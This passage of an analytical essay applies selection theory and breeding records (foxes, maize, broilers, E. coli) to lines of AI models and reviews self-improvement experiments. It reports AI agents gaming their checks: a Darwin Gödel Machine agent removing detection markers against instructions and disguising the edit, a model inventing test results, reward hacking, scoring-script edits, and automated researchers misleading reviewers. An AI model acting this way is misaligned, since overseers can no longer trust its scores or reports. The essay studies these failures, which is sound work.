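| 10% | 2.6% | 54% | 48 |
| 100% | 91% | almost 100% | 7 |

The theorem predicts that deception takes over in every row. For a line of trained models with ten generations, that prediction would be badly misleading if the advantage were 1% or 10%. For an agent whose code goes through fifty generations in a few weeks, a 10% advantage would already be a serious problem. Over these periods, the outcome depends on the size of the advantage, which neither Harris nor Lo and Zhao try to estimate for real systems.

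In a finite population, chance also affects which traits spread. Suppose one of the laboratory's 100 candidates in each round has a trait that makes it 10% more likely to win than each of its rivals, and later generations keep the trait once a winner has had it. The lineage then has a 10.5% chance of acquiring the trait within ten rounds, compared with 9.6% for a neutral trait. Over fifty rounds, the chances are 42% and 39%, so with one parent per round, luck accounts for nearly all of this risk. Both models leave out this effect because they treat populations as large enough for average shares to be exact.

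They also leave out developers who respond to what they see. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power a program's descendants get but never retrain a program. Suppose deception gives a 10% advantage and developers remove it from a fraction c of the successors that inherit it. If c is 5%, about 45% of the population will still be deceptive in the long run. If c is above about 9%, the trait dies out. A modest but steady correction can therefore reverse the theorem's prediction, provided developers can detect the trait.

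Nobody repairs the evaluator in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* either, but its explicit rates make Lo and Zhao's comparison of speeds more informative about short periods. With their baseline numbers, Lamarckian evolution leaves about 12% of the original regret after ten generations, and agent-directed evolution with one variant typically leaves less than 0.1%. Under Darwinian evolution, the favoured type typically makes up about 0.02% of the population by then, and still less than 1% after fifty generations. This supports the limited conclusion that, when the useful type is rare and selection is mild, directed change produces nearly all the improvement over the number of generations a line of models is likely to have. The model doesn't show how large the directed steps are in real AI research, since Lo and Zhao chose the 10% and 50% figures for illustration.

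*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes systems that only carry improvements forward from systems that also change how they generate, judge or accept future improvements. Lo and Zhao's agent is the first kind, because its speed of learning, the reach of its variants and its evaluator all stay fixed. In Harris's model, each program designs successors in its own way, so design skill can change down a lineage, but locked copies still require a fixed standard of fitness. If AI systems rewrite the graders that choose among their successors, that standard could change from one generation to the next, and neither model's convergence result would apply.

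### Rival or accelerator

Design competes with selection when it changes all candidates in the same direction. If engineers correct the same fault in every candidate, the candidates differ less in that fault, and selection has less variation to act on. This is why the favoured type stayed rare in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian case. Developers need this kind of design against an unwanted trait, because it can act faster than selection and does not require a better candidate to appear first.

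But design can also speed up selection by making candidates more varied. In the running example, the rate of false reports had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across candidates, and choosing the best of 100 raised the rate by 1.25 points before inheritance. If AI agents proposed bolder changes and the standard deviation doubled, the same choice would raise it by 2.5 points. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 at the original standard deviation would raise it by only about 1.9 points.

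In one round, the same AI agent can work against selection on a known fault by fixing it everywhere, and strengthen selection on faults nobody has looked for by trying several new training methods that differ in them. If the agent also aims its proposals at the score that the grader uses, design and selection push towards the same mistakes. Design then offers no protection against those mistakes, and the lineage reaches them in fewer generations.

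## What animal and plant breeding achieved in known numbers of generations

For most of their history, animal and plant breeders could change an organism only by choosing its parents, so breeding records show how far selection can move a trait with almost no design.

### Foxes selected for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, only for tameness. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that the experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia, and used about 45,000 foxes over 40 years. In the later years, only 4% or 5% of male offspring and about 20% of females became parents. Nobody trained the foxes, so that any change would come from breeding.

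With two sexes, the effective population size is 4MF/(M + F), where M and F are the numbers of breeding males and females. The founders therefore had an effective size of about 92.

Staff tested the pups every month by offering them food and trying to stroke them. In the sixth generation they had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. The first two figures in this table come from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog* (2017) and the others from Trut:

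| Generation | Elite share |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 2% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70% to 80% |

The breeder's equation predicts faster progress than the foxes made. Keeping the tamest 4.5% of males and 20% of females gives an average selection intensity of about 1.75. Trut's team estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how foxes react to a person, so the predicted response is about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If elite foxes are the upper end of a bell curve of tameness, raising their share from 2% to 75% takes a shift of 2.7 standard deviations. At the predicted rate, this would take fewer than five generations, but it took at least 24.

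Only the rise from 2% to 10% was as fast as predicted. To avoid inbreeding, the team also mated its foxes with animals from commercial farms, which probably slowed the response to selection.

### The dispute over the foxes

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the fox experiment's founders to fur farms in eastern Canada, though popular accounts often describe them as wild. People had bred foxes on those farms since the late 1800s, and some animals were already unusually friendly. Mitochondrial DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes pointed to Canadian ancestry in all 24. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* likewise concludes from the rapid response in the first ten generations that selection acted on variation the founders already had.

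The larger dispute is about side traits. After eight to ten generations, Trut's team noticed white patches in the foxes, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. Belyaev believed that selection for tameness had caused these changes, and many biologists took the experiment as proof of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appear together in domestic animals.

Lord and colleagues point out that white patches and floppy ears already occurred on the Canadian farms. White patches were more common in the tame line than in unselected farm foxes (12% versus 1%), and so were curled tails (9% versus 1%). But they found no data showing that tamer foxes within the line were more likely to have these traits. Drift alone could explain the difference in such a small population.

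Fox skull measurements also provide little support for the domestication syndrome. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, found that tame and unselected farm foxes differed from wild foxes nearly three times as much as they differed from each other.

Other biologists defended the syndrome. Melinda Zeder replied that finding domestication traits in the founders can't count as evidence against a domestication syndrome, according to a summary by Gleeson and Wilson (2023) in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origins but calls the criteria too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*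 that the data are still too limited to show the syndrome exists.

None of this casts doubt on the increase in tameness. But a single tame line isn't enough to determine what caused the white patches. If several separately bred lines all developed them, drift would be an unlikely explanation. An AI laboratory with one line of models has the same difficulty when it tries to explain a quirk in them.

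### A century of selection on corn

Breeders in Illinois have selected corn for oil and protein since 1896, at one generation a year. From one starting population they bred a high line and a low line for each trait. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations:

| Content of the grain | Start | High line | Low line |
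|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8% to 12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4% to 6% | 20% | 1% |

Protein gains in the high-protein line hardly slowed. According to *The Effects of Selection* (1915), the line's protein content rose from 10.9% to 14.83% in at most 17 years, or about 0.23 percentage points per generation. The average over the whole century was about 0.21.

The low lines did stop, which *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes to the limits of measurement for oil and to physiological limits for protein. When the breeders reversed selection in these lines after 48 generations, the corn responded quickly, so plenty of variation remained.

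Many small genetic differences made this possible. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines that revealed about 50 regions of the genome affecting oil content. None accounted for more than about 0.3 percentage points of the 17-point difference between the lines.

Selection on existing variants can produce plants far outside the original range. Suppose 50 useful variants each occur independently in half of the founding population. The chance of inheriting all 50 in a single set of chromosomes is about one in 10^15, so no founder would have had all of them, but repeated selection and crossing can still bring them together.

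Hill also gives a theoretical limit: if many genes have tiny effects, the total response from existing variation is at most 2N_e times the response in one early generation. This is because, in organisms with two copies of each gene, variation shrinks by the fraction 1/(2N_e) per generation, and the response shrinks with it. An effective size of 100 allows 200 times the first response. For models with one parent each, the corresponding total is N_e times the first response, so a laboratory that keeps a single winner uses up its existing variation in one round.

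### Broiler chickens from 1957 to 2005

Broilers are chickens raised for meat. Some research flocks preserve strains that nobody has selectively bred since a particular year, so scientists can raise old and modern birds side by side. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* cites one such comparison, in which 56-day-old birds weighed 0.90 kg in a 1957 strain and 4.20 kg in a 2005 strain, about 4.7 times as much. The 2005 birds also needed 1.92 grams of feed per gram of growth, compared with 2.85 for the 1957 birds.

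Better feed explains little of the differences between 1957 and 2001 birds. Hill reports that genetics accounted for 80% or more of them in trials with old and modern diets.

These comparisons don't show how many generations passed or what share of birds the companies kept. If a generation took 12 to 18 months, the 48 years covered 32 to 48 generations. If breeding produced 80% of the gain, it raised weight by roughly 3% to 4% per generation. Hill puts the heritability of body weight at about 25%. If the standard deviation of weight was about 10% of the average, companies could have achieved that gain by breeding from the heaviest 11% to 30% of birds. They probably bred from a smaller share, because they were also improving other traits.

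Further gains in growth rate may be small. Modern broilers reach a slaughter weight of 2.2 kg in 34 to 35 days, and *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* calculates that growth at the apparent biological limit would shorten this by only 1.2 days.

### Side effects in farm animals

Broiler companies controlled which birds reproduced, but the birds still developed faults. Their muscle outgrew the heart and lungs that supply it with oxygen. This makes broilers prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen linked to heart failure. In a comparison of two strains, the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites. According to *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality*, however, rapid growth doesn't inevitably lead to heart failure.

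Selecting farm animals for production has caused leg, heart and fertility problems, according to a 1998 review by Rauw and colleagues. In 2021, van Marle-Köster and Visser still listed poor fertility, lameness and udder infections in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*. They attribute these problems to breeding goals that concentrated on growth and neglected health, welfare and fertility.

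High milk yield leaves dairy cows with too little energy around the time an embryo implants. *Research in Reproduction* reports that about 60% of attempts at pregnancy fail, though other causes may contribute. Selecting pigs for more offspring has also led to more runts and more unhealthy fetuses.

Breeders can select on the right measurement and still favor a cause they did not intend. In the maize experiment with transgenes, scientists selected for the activity of a gene they had inserted, but they ended up selecting for a native gene with the same promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active.

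Companies may have knowingly accepted some side effects if heavier birds earned them more than lame birds cost them. But a bird that dies before slaughter earns nothing, so at least the extra deaths went against the breeders' intent. This is the best-documented case of selection producing results that breeders didn't want while people fully controlled reproduction. Comparing AI development to domestication therefore supports both the worry about side effects and the hope of control.

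### The selection index as a remedy

The usual remedy is a selection index, a weighted sum of several traits. Let x be a wanted trait and y an unwanted one, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of ρ between them. Breeders then choose parents by:

I = x − wy

The weight w is the penalty on the unwanted trait. With a selection intensity of i, the selection differentials on the two traits are:

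S_x = i(1 − wρ)/√(1 + w² − 2wρ)

S_y = i(ρ − w)/√(1 + w² − 2wρ)

Without a penalty, S_y is iρ, as in the earlier formula for an unwanted trait. If w equals ρ, S_y is zero and S_x is i√(1 − ρ²). Removing the side effect then costs this much selection on the wanted trait:

| Correlation, ρ | Selection given up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 40% |

In the running example, false reports have a correlation of 0.1 with the benchmark score. The laboratory could cancel the expected selection for them by subtracting 0.1 times each candidate's rate of false reports from its score, with both measured in standard deviations. This would lose only 0.5% of the selection on the score. A larger penalty would push the rate down. But the laboratory would first have to measure false reports and know roughly how they correlate with the score.

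Animal breeders' task is harder because the same genes can affect several traits, so breeders need to know the genetic correlations between traits as well as the observed ones. Hill notes that even a simple model of four traits has 30 variances and covariances, and that few datasets are large enough to estimate them well.

Broiler companies selected against body fat, which stopped it from increasing without stopping growth but reversed little of the earlier increase. In a trial comparing 1957 and 1991 strains, carcass fat was 9.4% in the old strain and 15.3% in the new one, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. In a second trial, the difference between 1957 and 2001 strains was 5.3 points. Between 1991 and 2001, the modern birds' weight advantage over the 1957 strain grew by another 0.8 kg.

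Hill reported in 2010 that leg quality and survival in broilers had also improved once breeders gave these traits more emphasis in selection. He described this as recent, and companies had founded specialist meat lines about half a century earlier, so the faults had had decades to build up before breeders addressed them.

Fertility has been harder to repair. *Research in Reproduction* found that fertility in dairy cattle had improved little over the preceding decade, despite a lot of research. Heritability tends to be lowest for traits such as fertility, so choosing more fertile parents changes the next generation only slightly.

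Better prediction can help breeders select for traits they can't observe directly. Bulls don't produce milk, for example, so breeders used to judge young bulls by their ancestors. For young bulls in the United States, adding DNA data raised the observed accuracy of milk yield predictions from 0.32 to at least 0.56.

### A new ability in *E. coli*

The foxes, corn and chickens mostly changed by having more or less of something their founders already had. In the Virginia chicken lines, another long selection experiment, *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* traced about 40% of the response to a confirmed set of variants from the founding flock. New mutations also contribute, but slowly. Hill estimates that they add roughly 0.1 percentage points to heritability per generation. At that rate, a genetically uniform population would need about 500 generations to reach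 a heritability of one third, even if it lost no variants.

According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, the biologist Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* began in the late 1980s with 12 populations, which researchers still move to fresh broth every day. The researchers don't choose which bacteria reproduce. Bacteria that multiply faster leave more descendants, and all 12 populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations.

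The broth also contains citrate, which the original bacteria couldn't use as food under these conditions. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, report that one lineage gained the ability to feed on it after about 31,000 generations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, note that no other population had done so after 30 years. When the experiment passed 68,000 generations, the ability had arisen once in the nearly 800,000 generations that the 12 populations had together spent without it.

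The ability needed several mutations. Earlier events, still only partly understood, created the conditions for it. Some mutations then produced a weak form of the ability, and others refined it. Selection can't favour a combination of mutations before it exists, and a step that brings no advantage by itself spreads only by chance.

The wait also depends on what the environment selects for. Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute common readings of the result in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They and a colleague had earlier selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate, and within about 100 generations obtained bacteria that could use it. The figure of 31,000 generations is therefore not a general waiting time for new abilities, or even for growth on citrate.

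Leiby and colleagues also found that three other lineages had come to need citrate to grow best on glucose, because it helped them take up iron. These lineages had adapted to an incidental ingredient of their environment. An AI agent might similarly come to depend on a peculiarity of its test set-up.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Population | Share that became parents | Generations | Response |
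|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes | 130 founders, effective size about 92 | 4% to 5% of males, about 20% of females | 30 to 35 | Elite share from about 2% in generation 6 to 70–80% |
| Corn, high oil | One founding population | No figure in Hill's review | 100 | Oil from 4–6% to 20% |
| Broilers | Effective size probably about 100 in breeding flocks | About 11% to 30% (calculated above) | 32 to 48 (assumed) | Weight at 56 days from 0.90 to 4.20 kg |
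| *E. coli* | 12 large populations | No breeder chose | About 31,000 | Growth on citrate in one population |

At its average pace, OpenAI would produce about 33 post-trained models in five years, roughly as many generations as the foxes had. But the same number of generations may not lead to the same amount of change. Foxes, corn and chickens have two parents, so breeding can combine useful gene variants from many ancestors. A single-parent line of AI models can't do this unless developers merge models or copy methods between them.

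AI can also change much faster than any of these organisms, because a new training method can add a complex ability in one step. We therefore can't use the *E. coli* record to estimate how long an AI lineage would take to acquire a new ability.

The causes of side effects also differ. A chicken's heart has to supply its muscle with oxygen, and no breeder can remove that need. False reports correlate with the score in the invented laboratory only because of a grading error, which developers can fix.

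A selection index may work less well for AI than for chickens because some models seem to detect when they are being tested. The index does not penalise a candidate that makes false reports only when nobody is testing it.

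## What experiments with self-modifying AI systems found

Since 2025, several research groups have built systems in which AI agents rewrite programs, test the new versions and build on those that score well. In some of these systems, the agents rewrite their own code. The experiments are small, but the researchers know how many candidates there were and which ones became parents. AI companies rarely disclose this about their models. In one experiment, an agent earned a perfect score on a test for false reports by disabling the test, which is close to the invented laboratory's problem.

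### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system starts with a single coding agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) with tools for running commands and editing files. The model's weights never change, so successors can inherit only code and prompts.

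Each round has four steps:

1. A program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

A run lasted 80 rounds and produced one new agent per round. In the main experiment, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, so about 41 of them entered the archive.

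The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

α is the share of tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours agents that solve more tasks, and the second favours agents with fewer such children. When neither has children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, it is slightly less likely to be picked than the childless weaker one. The rule therefore continues many lineages, unlike a laboratory that builds only on its best candidate.

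Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. They also tried three simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
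| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors include two agents that scored lower than their parents. A laboratory that built only on its current best agent would have dropped both. The comparison is suggestive, but Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

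Part of the Polyglot gain was specific to the 50 tasks that guided the search, where the agent solved 38.0%. On the whole benchmark, the same agent solved 30.7% and the starting agent solved 14.2%. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores.

The inherited code also worked better with some models than with others. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

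Some of the changes that raised the score also served the designers' intent. The best SWE-bench agent checks its own work before submitting it. If the proposed fix is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts again, for up to three attempts. A problem counted as solved only if the fix passed real tests that the agent couldn't see, so submitting unfinished work earned nothing.

The main experiment ran for 80 rounds and cost roughly $22,000. The agents form a branching tree, so the line of descent from the first agent to the best one has fewer than 80 generations.

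### A perfect score after two edits

In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to fix a fault in the language model itself. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result without running the command. In one example, it listed six tests as passed and reported the problem fixed without running any tests.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, and could earn the second point only if no imitation appeared.

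One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and then tried various fixes, such as deleting invented results from the model's answers. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits, one of which removed the markers despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to imitate, so the test detected no false reports, even though the model kept making them.

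The score didn't show that the agent had cheated. Zhang and colleagues observed that the agent hadn't solved the problem and traced its score to the code change. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a "structured format", which sounds like routine tidying. The agent couldn't see the functions that checked for false reports. This kind of cheating was more common when the researchers left those functions visible.

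An agent wrote this trick in one step, as directed variation, rather than through selection over many generations. The score then ranked it above every honest solution. A laboratory that always builds on the top scorer would have made this agent the only parent of the next generation. The Darwin Gödel Machine normally bars agents with a perfect score from becoming parents, because they have nothing left to improve. If that rule also applied in this run, it happened to keep the cheat from spreading.

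One known cheat among 150 new agents gives only a rough estimate of how often such edits arise. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.7%. If the rate were one in 150, about half of all rounds with 100 independent candidates would contain at least one such edit.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The paper presents this as a way to approximate the original Gödel machine. Harris's lineage exponent has the same purpose, since it values a program for what its descendants achieve. But if a cheat passes to descendants and raises their scores, judging by clade would favour it too.

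### AlphaEvolve and its open-source relatives

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs for problems that users give it rather than rewriting itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user usually supplies the program that scores the candidates. Only correct programs with high scores join the population from which the system picks new parents. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system can preserve variety by keeping separate subpopulations or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

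For many mathematical problems, a program can check the answer exactly. If the task is to pack circles into a square, the scorer can calculate whether any overlap. A confident report doesn't raise the score, so the hypothetical laboratory's fault couldn't spread under this kind of scoring.

An exact scorer can still reward the wrong thing if the user leaves out a requirement. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the rewards that led it to valid solutions. Before then, faster search could have reached invalid solutions sooner, as the wrong-target theorem in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* predicts.

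The best data on how deep such searches go come from open-source systems of the same kind. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four systems, each run lasting 100 rounds. The median number of generations from the starting program to a run's best program was six for mathematical problems and four for competitive programming. Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program.

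This changes how to interpret the high generation counts for automated search. If four to six generations per 100 rounds were typical, a day of 1,440 one-minute rounds would produce a line of descent about 60 to 90 generations long, but the proportion could be quite different in longer runs.

About 30% of the lines of code that these systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Their most common edit was adjusting numerical settings, but structural changes, efficiency gains and new software libraries were more likely to raise the score.

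Pelleriti and colleagues also checked whether programs had overfitted to the visible score. On the competitive programming problems, the search used public tests, and the researchers scored the resulting programs on private ones. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 private points on the same problem. The choice of search method can therefore determine whether selection on a visible score raises or lowers private performance.

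### AIDE² and hidden scores

AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, deals with this problem by hiding the score that decides which versions are kept. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set of AI research tasks and sees a public score as it works. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it gets a higher grade than every earlier version on private data, which the research agent never sees. Every version has the same budget, so none can win by using more.

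Only the best version so far becomes a parent. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, so the final agent is seven generations from the first. It tried between two and 22 rewrites for each one it accepted. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

The count of seven acceptances alone is weak evidence for the sustained trend that Srikanth and colleagues infer from it. In a series of 100 random scores from the same distribution, about four scores after the first beat every earlier one. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, no more than would be expected by chance.

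Tests on other tasks are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. However, progress was uneven, as the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four.

The researchers also measured reward hacking, which here means raising a score without a matching improvement in what it stands for. They asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and showed them only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then inserted the programs into the training of complete models and checked how much of the speedup remained. The first agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The engineers' agent did so in 39%.

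Nobody had selected for this trait, so it may be a correlated response in the direction developers want. Hidden grading is a plausible reason, because a research agent that exploits quirks of the public score tends to do worse on private data, and the system then rejects it. In the formula S = i·ρ·σ, hidden grading would make ρ, the correlation between reward hacking and the deciding score, negative.

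The evidence for that explanation is limited. The drop from 55% to 32% was from 21 cases to 12. If the cases were independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 2 to 45 percentage points. All the versions also belong to one line with a single parent per generation, so drift could have contributed, as it may have with the foxes' white patches. The outer agent's edits could also have lowered reward hacking, since one of them added a standing reminder that private data would decide the score.

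Srikanth and colleagues could separate these causes by running the same test on the rewrites the system rejected. If the rejected rewrites hacked the reward more often than the accepted ones, selection would explain part of the decline. If both hacked it equally rarely, the outer agent's edits would be the better explanation.

The final agent also contains code that does nothing useful. One rule was meant to stop it from picking a solution that scored high by luck, but never changed which solution it picked. The rule is a neutral trait that later versions inherited because it was part of a version that was selected. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the agent improve its performance and which are leftovers from earlier steps.

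Another edit changed the evaluation itself. One task's scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the agent patched the script to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the patch repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But it probably also raised the agent's own grade, and an agent that can repair a scoring script might also be able to change it to cheat. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, access to the record of tool calls was enough to defeat the test.

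The researchers also tested whether an improved agent is better at improving agents. They used the version from step 47 to run the outer loop in three runs and the engineers' agent in three more. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, and the runs varied too much to show a difference. So there is no evidence yet that this kind of self-improvement speeds itself up.

### Drift within a single agent

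An agent can also drift from its designed intent without selection among variants. Work from 2025 on an "Alignment Tipping Process" and on agents that "misevolve" describes this drift in agents that learn from their own experience. A change that a single agent learns is not selection, even if the researchers call it evolution. It belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation.

This kind of drift would matter for selection if a developer ran many learning agents and copied the most successful, because what each agent had learned would then be a heritable difference between candidates. Suppose 100 copies of an agent work for a week, and ten of them learn that users rarely check a claim that the work is done. If one of those ten gets the best ratings and the developer copies its memory to all 100, what it learned spreads to every copy in one round. To measure how much selection adds,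 the developer could let a second group learn for just as long and copy the memory of an agent picked at random.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The experiments so far aimed to improve performance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a search for ways to reduce unwanted traits. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and answering confidently without knowing the answer. The models to be repaired were small and open-weight, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

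For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before it had any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

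The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, they reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

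The failures became less common but did not disappear. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap on the benchmarks they were trying to improve. These shares are direct estimates of the correction rate c, and they are close to the 0.23 that the invented laboratory needs to keep its rate of false reports steady under strong selection. But that laboratory has to repeat the correction in every generation. Chen and colleagues tested one round and didn't check whether the improvement survives extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

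For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents also had far more attempts: their result is the best of roughly 150 methods per failure, while people submitted about four ideas per failure. If both groups' methods were equally good on average and varied equally, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of repeated trials than for the agents having better ideas.

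In a related comparison, 30 searches that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents' proposals were quite uniform. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A failure that this approach can't fix might persist through many more trials.

A monitor that read the records afterwards found that these agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents tried to mislead the reviewer or built training data that imitated a benchmark. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three in its search.

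In the Darwin Gödel Machine's test for false reports, by contrast, the agent that cheated scored highest. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues had the code reviewed before scoring and kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could edit the code that produced the evidence of their cheating. But the 2.4% covers only cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

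The experiment closest to a real line of models used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and raised the alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Part of the 65% may be overfitting, because the search targeted the simulated conversations that had served as an independent check in the main experiment.

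The method also works only if someone can measure the failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research involves tasks that are hard to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no system intends to deceive. In that case, developers would believe they had corrected a trait when they hadn't, and the true correction rate would be lower than the measured one.

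### From agent code to lines of models

| Experiment | Candidates | Generations to the best version | Who becomes a parent | What passes on | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, main run | 80 | Fewer than 80 | Any working agent, good ones more often | Agent code | None found |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, false tool use | 150 | 2 | Probably the same rule | Agent code | Top scorer disabled the test |
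| Relatives of AlphaEvolve | About 100 per run | 4 to 6 (medians) | Differs by system | Program text | Overfitting to public tests |
| AIDE² | 99 | 7 | Only the best so far | Agent code | Reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% |
| Automated alignment researchers | About 150 per failure | No single line of descent | Agents build on shared results | Training methods and notes | Cheating in 2.4% of attempts |

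These runs were brief, but they did not have especially few generations. AIDE² went through seven generations in eight days, while a line of base models might go through five to 20 in five years. A trick that takes two edits could therefore appear early in either.

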